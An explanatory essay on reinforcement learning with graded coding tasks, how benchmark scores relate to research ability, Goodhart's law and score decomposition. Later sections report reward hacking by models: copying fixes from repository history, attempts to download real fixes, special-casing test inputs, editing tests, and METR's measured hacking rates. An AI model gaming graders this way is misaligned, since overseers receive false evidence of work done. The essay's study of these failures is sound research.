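# Reinforcement learning on graded coding tasks, and whether benchmark scores outrun research ability

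## Graded coding tasks, benchmark scores and research skill

Companies that build large language models train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. When the grader is automatic, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Programming suits this method well because a computer can easily run the model's code and check the result. Coding also supplies many of the best-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Forecasters treat rising coding scores as evidence about how soon AI systems will do AI research.

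Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of tasks similar to those in a coding benchmark, and the model's score on that benchmark rises by twenty points. How much better has the model become at AI research?

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that coding scores are a fair proxy for a major part of AI research, because so much of that research is engineering. The opposing view is that these scores mostly reflect which skills the companies chose to train. Both could be partly right. Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, but he also writes that it is unclear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate.

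### A small task and its grader

One of the tasks that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces is fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters. The pattern used to end in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also matches just before a final line break, so usernames ending in a line break got through. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the true end.

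The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the repair, and it has to produce a code change. Then two sets of tests run. The first set contains tests that the old code fails and the new code must pass. For example, one might submit a username with a trailing line break and expect it to be rejected. The second set contains tests that must keep passing, such as checks that ordinary usernames are still accepted and that the rest of the login code still works. Without the second set, a change that rejected every username would pass. The model has no access to either set, and it succeeds only if every test passes.

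A task whose result a program can check in this way is a *verifiable task*, and the checking program is the *grader*. An *environment* is the task packaged with its files, tools and grader, so that a model can act in it and get a score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They found that the distinction between "environment" and "task" is fuzzy in practice, and that buyers use the same packages for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking and as a source of worked examples for models to imitate. A training task and a benchmark task can therefore be the same kind of object, even in the format of their tests.

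Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 51 further tests that check whether existing behaviour still works. The reference solutions change about 33 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding which lines to change. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend the format to other languages, issues with images and new features.

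### Reading a score

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and prompts and runs the loop in which it acts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. A rise in a score is therefore evidence about the model only if the rest of the set-up stayed the same. The harness can have a large effect on scores. Jimenez and colleagues measured Claude 2 at 1.96% when a keyword search chose which files to show it, and at 4.8% when it got the files that the real fix had edited. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generous machine set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

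Models also give different results from one attempt to the next. *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual way to estimate it. Draw *n* attempts at a task, count the *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

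then average over tasks. With 2 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is about 53%.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 indicates how consistently a model solves the tasks it is able to solve. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.1% at pass@1 and 36.7% at pass@3 on 60 Python tasks, so extra attempts barely helped, and it solved nearly the same tasks every time. On 60 Go tasks, its score rose from 15.0% to 25.0%. A model could therefore improve its pass@1 score on Go just by becoming more reliable on tasks it already solves occasionally. Scores on such small benchmarks are also imprecise. GLM-4.7 led on Go with 17.2%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.7% to 25.8%, which included the scores of all six other models.

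Forecasters often prefer a measure that does not top out at 100%. The *time horizon* is the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, took 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, ran the models and fitted a logistic curve of this form for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

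where *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, *σ* is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and *h* is the horizon. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time. The tasks run from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) through converting data between formats (56 minutes) to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at around 50 minutes, on a trend that had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A horizon of 50 minutes does not mean that a model can do any 50-minute job. It refers to tasks like the ones in the set, and every task in the set has an automatic score.

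### Which parts of research give quick feedback

AI research includes a lot of work of that kind and a lot of other work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier lab into six categories and over sixty tasks. A coarser split into seven parts is enough here. The right-hand column is a judgement about typical cases, and people who do the work could reasonably dispute some entries.

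| Part of research | Example | Quick automatic feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Write the code for a new training method | Yes, tests can run in minutes |
| Debugging | Find out why a training run diverges | Mostly, since the fault goes away or stays |
| Running experiments | Launch twenty runs and restart the ones that crash | Partly: crashes show at once, a wrong setting may never show |
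| Choosing questions | Decide whether the method deserves a month of computing | No |
| Designing tests | Find the comparison that would separate two explanations | Rarely |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether a one-point gain is real | Rarely |
| Changing course | Drop a line of work that still looks promising to others | No |

The last four rows make up what people call research judgement or research taste. Nobody can write a grader for "was this the right question?" as they can for a username check, because the answer may take months to arrive, and it never arrives for questions nobody pursued.

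Some research problems can be graded too, because progress on them can be measured with a number. Clark points out that the design of kernels, the low-level code that maps operations onto chips, has easily verifiable rewards. Clark also cites an Anthropic test in which models speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A model doing such a task has to decide what to try next, and is graded on the resulting speed, but somebody has already chosen the question and the measure.

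How much this matters depends on what holds research back. Clark thinks the field mostly advances by scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with very little need for unusual insight. Epoch AI worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects that have no clear criterion of success. If implementing, debugging and running experiments take 70% of a project's hours, and judgement takes the rest, making the first group ten times faster with AI would cut the project to 37% of its former time. That is a large speedup, about 2.7 times, but judgement would then take up about four fifths of the remaining hours.

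### Goodhart's law in four forms

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually shortened to the claim that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stood for once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Each has a counterpart in coding, where the measure is the benchmark score and the goal is the ability to do the work.

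*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, whatever scores highest probably also had a lucky error. Say a company saves twenty equally good versions of a model during training, and repeated runs of the benchmark scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the twenty scores will be, on average, 3.7 points above the true level. Picking the top version does no harm, but the published score is too high.

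In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the far end. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Among models that solve a tenth to a half of a benchmark, a higher score probably does mean more skill. Near the top, many of the unsolved tasks have faulty tests. OpenAI, which stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, although the issue never mentions that name. A correct fix that uses another name fails. A model can pass only by guessing the name or having already seen the answer, so passing doesn't show the skill that the benchmark measures at lower scores.

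*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure by changing something that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which two tests that used to agree for good reasons agree less. A coding equivalent would be training a model in habits that help on repository tasks, such as looking for one short edit in a popular Python project. Scores may then rise on every benchmark with that format, and a forecaster who counts two such benchmarks as independent evidence will be overconfident.

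The *adversarial* form needs a second party whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. One variety, the cobra effect, takes its name from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Rewarding a model for passing tests creates the same sort of incentive. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that cheat by checking out later versions of the repository, where the fix already exists. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the grader's reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether or not the model "wants" anything. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects on the grounds that its models were too weak to produce them. By early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward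 hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

The damage from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model where the measure is the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, optimising the measure produces only a weak Goodhart effect. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Run-to-run noise in a benchmark is probably close to the harmless case, but a loophole in a grader looks more like the harmful one, since it can give full marks for no work.

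### Four sources of a score gain

For a forecaster the useful step is to split a rise in a score by where it came from. With the harness held fixed,

$$\Delta S = A + T + F + L.$$

*A* is the part due to ability that would also help on quite different work. *T* is skill specific to the targeted type of task. *F* is the change in *false passes*, results that the grader accepts although they do not do the task. *L* is the gain from *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems, near copies of them, or their solutions in the training data.

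If a model improves from 50 passes to 70 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, 8 of the 20 extra passes might come from *A*, 7 from *T*, 2 from *F* and 3 from *L* (these numbers are invented). Only the 8 are relevant to research in general, and even they may not reflect research judgement. The skill behind the 7 is useful to anyone who fixes bugs in Python projects, which is part of a research engineer's job.

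No one observes the four quantities directly, but there is a test for each. A single pass can also have more than one cause, as when a model partly remembers a fix and works out the rest. A careful reviewer finds false passes by reading the code. Gains from leaked problems disappear on new problems of the same kind. Skill specific to the task type carries over to those new problems but fades as the type of work changes. *A* is what remains after accounting for the other three.

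An audit can sometimes limit how much of a score gain one source could explain. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* judged about 30% of the tasks broken, but tests that let incomplete fixes through made up a minority of the faults. Human reviewers picked these low-coverage tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, and a pipeline of AI agents did so in 4.1%. Even if all those tasks had turned from failures into false passes, they would explain at most 9.4 points of the 57-point rise. False passes by other routes, such as copying the fix from the repository's history, would add to that.

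### The transfer ratio

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set out the four forms, suggests a remedy for the regressional one: optimise one measure, and estimate the true value with another whose errors are independent. A benchmark that nobody trained towards can play that part. The *transfer ratio* is the gain on tasks that were not targeted divided by the gain on targeted ones, both in log-odds:

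$$R = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(q_1) - \operatorname{logit}(q_0)}{\operatorname{logit}(p_1) - \operatorname{logit}(p_0)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here *p* is the score on the targeted benchmark and *q* the score on the other one, before (0) and after (1) the training.

Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 70% on a targeted benchmark and from 40% to 48% on a fresh one. The odds go from 1 to 2.33 on the targeted benchmark, a gain of 0.85 in log-odds, and from 0.67 to 0.92 on the fresh one, a gain of 0.33. The ratio of the two gains is about 0.38, so a bit over a third of the improvement carried over to the fresh benchmark.

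The ratio uses log-odds because percentage points understate gains near the ends of the scale. In points, it would have been 8/20, or 0.40. If the targeted benchmark had instead risen from 90% to 95%, the ratio in points would have been 8/5, as if the training had helped the fresh tasks more than the targeted ones. In log-odds, the rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, and the ratio is 0.44. Log-odds also have a basis in item response theory, the branch of test statistics that Kwa and colleagues drew on for the time horizon. It models the chance of success as *σ*(ability − difficulty), so an equal gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on an easy task and on a hard one.

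Relative gains do worse than either. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a Transferability Index as the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. One of the paper's models, trained to imitate worked solutions in mathematics, has an index of 741.5%, as though it had improved more than seven times as much elsewhere as in mathematics. Nearly all of that comes from a single planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The model got worse on two of the other three benchmarks. Recomputing the index from the paper's scores in log-odds lowers it to about 240%, which is more plausible but still depends on that one benchmark, so it helps to look at each benchmark before averaging.

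Using log-odds leaves other problems unsolved. Broken tasks cap the achievable score below 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark is impossible, a rise from 80% to 88% counts as 0.61 in raw log-odds but as 1.7 on the solvable tasks. Sampling error also makes the ratio imprecise. Even with 500 fresh tasks, and with the two scores treated as independent, the 95% interval around the gain of 0.33 is wide enough to put the ratio anywhere between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Running both models on the same tasks narrows that range somewhat. The ratio also doesn't identify a cause. If a company also started from a better base model, scores on both benchmarks will rise, and a high ratio may reflect the base model more than any carry-over from the coding tasks. Most importantly, the ratio only measures carry-over to the kind of task used in its numerator. Fresh GitHub issues can show whether skill carries over to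 new GitHub issues, but testing whether it carries over to choosing a research question requires tasks that involve choosing one.

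## How reinforcement learning on graded code changes a model

The skills a coding score reflects depend partly on what the training can reward. A company trains the model by repeating one short step hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

A step begins with a task from the training set, such as the Django username repair. The model attempts it several times, often eight or sixteen, each time in a separate copy of the environment. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The model might edit the pattern straight away in one attempt, and in another first write a script that reproduces the bug. When an attempt ends, the grader runs the tests and returns a reward *R*. In the simplest scheme, *R* is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

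A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task every attempt would earn it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, therefore compares each attempt with the rest of its group. So does the variant used by Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, who trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks from the data company Surge AI. The result of the comparison is the attempt's *advantage*:

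$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Other splits give other values:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
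| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight, so a lone success on a hard task or a lone failure on an easy one is weighted heavily.

The step ends with a change to the model's weights *θ*. In simplified form,

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where *G* is the number of attempts, *x* is the task, *y<sub>i</sub>* is everything the model wrote during attempt *i*, and *π* is the probability that the model gives to that text. The update makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. Practical versions also limit how far a single update can push.

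In this basic form, every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt included a pointless detour, the detour becomes a little more likely too. Over many attempts this should mostly average out, because such detours also appear in failed attempts.

### Why hard tasks teach little

When all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. If each attempt passes with probability *q*, all *G* of them pass with probability *q<sup>G</sup>* and all fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*G*</sup>, so

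$$P(\text{no signal}) = q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

For eight attempts at a task that the model solves half the time, this probability is under 1%. Mehta and colleagues calculate that it rises to 43% at *q* = 0.1 and 66% at *q* = 0.05. At *q* = 0.01, it is 92%. Running 64 attempts instead of eight lowers the probability at *q* = 0.05 to about 4%, but takes eight times as much computing.

Buyers of environments therefore care a lot about difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Some tasks that start at 0% become learnable after the model has improved on easier ones, but at any given time, pass/fail training works mainly on tasks the model already passes occasionally.

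### Partial credit

An obvious remedy is to reward attempts for the share of tests they pass. Mehta and colleagues do this, but give zero to any attempt that breaks existing behaviour, however much of the new work it completes. Suppose a task has twelve requested checks and eight attempts score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. None would have passed outright, so under pass/fail grading the group would provide no training signal. With partial credit, the best attempt has an advantage of +1.81. One of the attempts that scored 0 may have passed all twelve checks but broken an existing test.

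Partial credit gives a model more signal than pass/fail reward, but it doesn't necessarily improve results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models on programming problems with each kind of reward and otherwise identical settings. Partial credit sped up early learning in their main experiment but didn't reliably improve the final scores. One model, Qwen3-4B, ended at 46.4% with pass/fail reward and 44.2% with partial credit. In the main experiment, the two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of the training tasks.

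Li and colleagues' explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass most tests but have no way of passing the rest, while a nearly correct program may fail most of them because of a small mistake. When no attempt in a group is fully correct, the updates from the partial scores conflict and largely cancel out.

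Partial credit seems to matter more when pass/fail reward gives no signal. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model had seen. On one family of these puzzles, their starting model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, and pass/fail training did not help. Training on partial credit alone stopped improving the model after about 100 steps, with almost no full solutions. But when they trained first on partial credit and then switched to pass/fail, the model's rate of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch on ordinary programming problems and saw no gain, probably because their models could already solve many of them.

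Another option is to have a second model score the work in progress. *FLARE* (2026) compared this with pass/fail reward on repository tasks, using the same starting model and number of attempts. The model trained with pass/fail reward averaged 37.8% over four benchmarks, and the one trained with model-graded reward scored higher on all four. The drawback is that the grader is now itself a language model, and training can exploit its errors.

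### What the reward can reach

When the tests are hidden, a model gets more reward if it reads the specification closely, because a missed requirement means a failed check. It also gets more if it tests its own work, since it can't see the grader's tests and has no reference solution to compare against. Persistence increases reward too, as long as continuing sometimes turns a failure into a pass. Training makes these habits more common without teaching them separately, because attempts that show them pass more often.

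Reinforcement learning on graded code rewards some habits that look like research judgement. A model that tests its own fix again and corrects a mistake it finds will score higher than one that stopped earlier. The extra test checks whether the work meets the specification, which the grader can determine.

Reinforcement learning on graded code can discourage a model from doubting a result that the grader accepts. For example, a model might be given the task of raising a classifier's accuracy, with a grader that checks only the final number. In one attempt, the model raises accuracy by three points. In another, it gets the same gain but notices that some test images have slipped into the training data. It removes them, and the gain disappears. The first attempt gets the higher reward, so the update makes the model less likely to behave as it did in the second. A task designer could add a check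 for leaked images, but only if they thought of that problem in advance.

Training also gives the model no direct signal about how well it chooses what to work on. Every attempt in a group starts from the same task, so comparing the attempts can't show whether another task would have been more worthwhile. The model might still get better at choosing as a side effect of other learning.

### New ability or more reliable sampling

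Pass/fail training works on tasks that a model already solves occasionally, so it might only make existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its starting model even when both get hundreds of attempts. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Two models trained on programming problems showed the same pattern, and their starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

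Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 11%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves both. If training samples attempts in groups of eight, all eight attempts at B fail 85% of the time and give no training signal, so most of the signal comes from A. If the success rate on A then rises to 90% and the rate on B falls to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

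Even if training only makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, it could still raise scores considerably. Yue and colleagues found that, with each of the six training algorithms they used, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

One objection to Yue and colleagues' finding was that the training runs had been too short. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise ProRL, a longer-running method that reached solutions that sampling from the starting model did not. Its gains were largest where that model was weak. The robot puzzles of Sun and colleagues are a clearer example, because the starting model had solved none of them in 128 attempts. Another objection was that Yue and colleagues had tested single answers, whereas coding agents work over many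 turns. Yue and colleagues had themselves named longer training and multi-turn interaction as possible ways past the limit.

Work from late 2026 still finds little new ability on self-contained problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with their starting models on mathematics and physics. It splits each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. Solving those problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a starting model answer competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain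 in pass@1. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

Results on agents mostly show the opposite. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that the trained agent's lead on tool-use tasks widened as *k* grew. Training the agent to imitate worked examples from the same data instead shrank the range of tasks it could solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested another coding skill, writing formal specifications of programs. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved.

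Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* Their trained agents also stayed ahead at every *k*, but individual steps had not generally improved. From the same point in a coding task, the trained model made the better next move only 46.8% of the time. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error, it made the better move 67.3% of the time and finished 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the starting model. Much of its lead disappeared under tight limits on the number of turns.

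An increase in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 stages and a model gets through each one, including any recovery from mistakes, 90% of the time. It finishes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the rate per stage to 98%, the model finishes 13% of the time. Under pass@k, this would count as a newly solved problem, although the model could already do every stage.

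So the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. For a forecaster, finishing long tasks that were out of practical reach is a real gain, and implementing and debugging code in a research project are such tasks. That gain is weaker evidence about work where the starting model can't do one of the stages at all, which may be true of designing an informative experiment. Most of these experiments also used far smaller models than the leading ones, with much less training, so they can't establish how far the largest training runs extend a model's abilities.

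### Why code, and where the tasks come from

Companies concentrate on code partly because it is cheap to grade, whereas marking the steps of a mathematical argument is expensive. They can also sell coding models. Barber and Denain describe coding as a huge market where training has already produced visible gains, while one of their interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them carries over less well to other skills. AI companies can also use better coding models themselves. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Google DeepMind's teams have looked particularly for environments related to machine learning.

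Developers make many of the training tasks from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe one pipeline that started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate, and the pipeline then ran the same kind of before-and-after check as SWE-bench. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the candidates. To get more tasks from each repository, developers also plant bugs in working code, for example by asking a model to introduce a subtle error or by removing a loop, and keep the bugs that make an existing test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Private code is also valuable for making tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired some defunct startups mainly for their repositories.

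Companies also buy tasks from outside. The figures below come from Barber and Denain and describe the market in about early 2026:

| Item | Reported price or spending |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000; $20,000 is rare |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | About 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 (an estimate by Mechanize, a supplier) |
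| Anthropic's possible spending on environments over a year | Over $1 billion, according to The Information in September 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2026 | About $19 billion (projected) |

Training a model on a task can cost more than the task itself, so buying a cheap but faulty one is a false economy. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Investors were still funding such companies that summer. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that one supplier's backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

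### A wider range of tasks and longer runs

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026, describes how the team generated about 800,000 checkable software tasks in-house, in more than nine programming languages. Buying that many at the prices above would have cost between $160 million and $1.6 billion.

In one experiment, the Qwen team widened the range of tasks for training on single answers. Earlier work had relied heavily on programming contests, so the team added tasks that involve calling software libraries, handling data formats, using different languages or writing secure code. It had no human-written tests for these tasks, so models generated candidate tests and the team kept the ones that agreed best with several independent solutions. Scores rose across several kinds of coding skill during training, but the team measured them on its own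 private benchmarks, and the experiment varied tasks only within coding.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on repository tasks over many turns. The average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team describes as an emerging ability to handle long coding tasks. This fits Zhu and colleagues' findings on recovery from mistakes. Longer runs could also include wasted effort, and the team penalised runs that exceeded a maximum number of turns. It also had to block the model's attempts to download the real fixes, a form of reward hacking that became more inventive as training continued.

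The finished model combines several specialists, and its results are mixed compared with Qwen3-Next, the team's general model. Its score rose from 52.9% to 66.2% on a benchmark of code editing in several languages, but fell from 62.3% to 60.6% on one covering a broad mix of programming tasks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 69.6% to 83.1%, while on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it barely changed. The gain in mathematics can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the team had also trained the model on trillions more words and word fragments, some of them from mathematical texts.

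## Passing the tests without doing the task

When a grader accepts a wrong solution, training makes similar solutions more common, and scores rise on any benchmark whose grader has the same flaw.

### How a grader accepts work that falls short

The most common cause is an incomplete set of tests. If the tests for the Django username repair tried only one bad name, "anna" followed by a line break, a change that rejected only that name would pass. An honest but careless attempt that fixed one login form and left the same fault in another would also pass. Adding stronger tests to two versions of SWE-bench changed the leaderboard rankings in about 25–41% of cases, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents.

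Rejecting only the tested name is an example of *special-casing*, where a program recognises known inputs and returns the expected output without computing it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

A model that can edit the tests or the scoring program can change them so that its score no longer depends on its solution. Overfitting to visible examples can happen less deliberately, when the model keeps revising its code until the examples pass and ends up with code that handles little else.

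A model can also look up the real fix when a benchmark is made from old public bugs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 found the public fix for a SWE-Bench Pro task and copied it without breaking any explicit rule. The copied code works, so a reviewer who sees only the code will find nothing wrong, but it is still a false pass because the task was to work out the fix.

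### Why a safe grader is hard to build

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy reward could lead to worse results by the true one. Call a complete way of behaving a *policy*, and write *J* for the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

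$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the rewards are unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen hides some differences between plans but never reverses their order.

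That changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only 60% of the time, earns an average reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1 to the owner. Switching from the kitchen plan to the attic plan therefore raises the reward but leaves the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable (a change of policy that raises one never lowers the other) only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same theorem covers the set of policies that already score close to the maximum. If the set of policies is finite, every true reward has a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from it and may be simpler.

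A test suite that covers only some of the requirements resembles the two-room reward. Language models sample their actions from a probability distribution, and training shifts the probabilities by small amounts, so the first theorem is the more relevant one. However, its proof covers only environments with finitely many states, and two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach either policy. How often models exploit a grader has to be measured.

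### Impossible tasks

METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found reward hacking in its own tests in 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases, and concludes that models knew users didn't want this behaviour. The rate depended heavily on the tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's reward-hacking rates for OpenAI's o3 as 30.4% on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 0.7% on HCAST, another METR task set. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could see the scoring function. If so, the risk is greatest on tasks where a model works directly to improve a number, including many of the gradable parts of AI research.

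Honest passes are hard to tell from false ones on ordinary tasks, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made honest passes impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass broke the instructions. They also discarded altered SWE-bench tasks whose tests could be passed with the original fix or with no change to the code.

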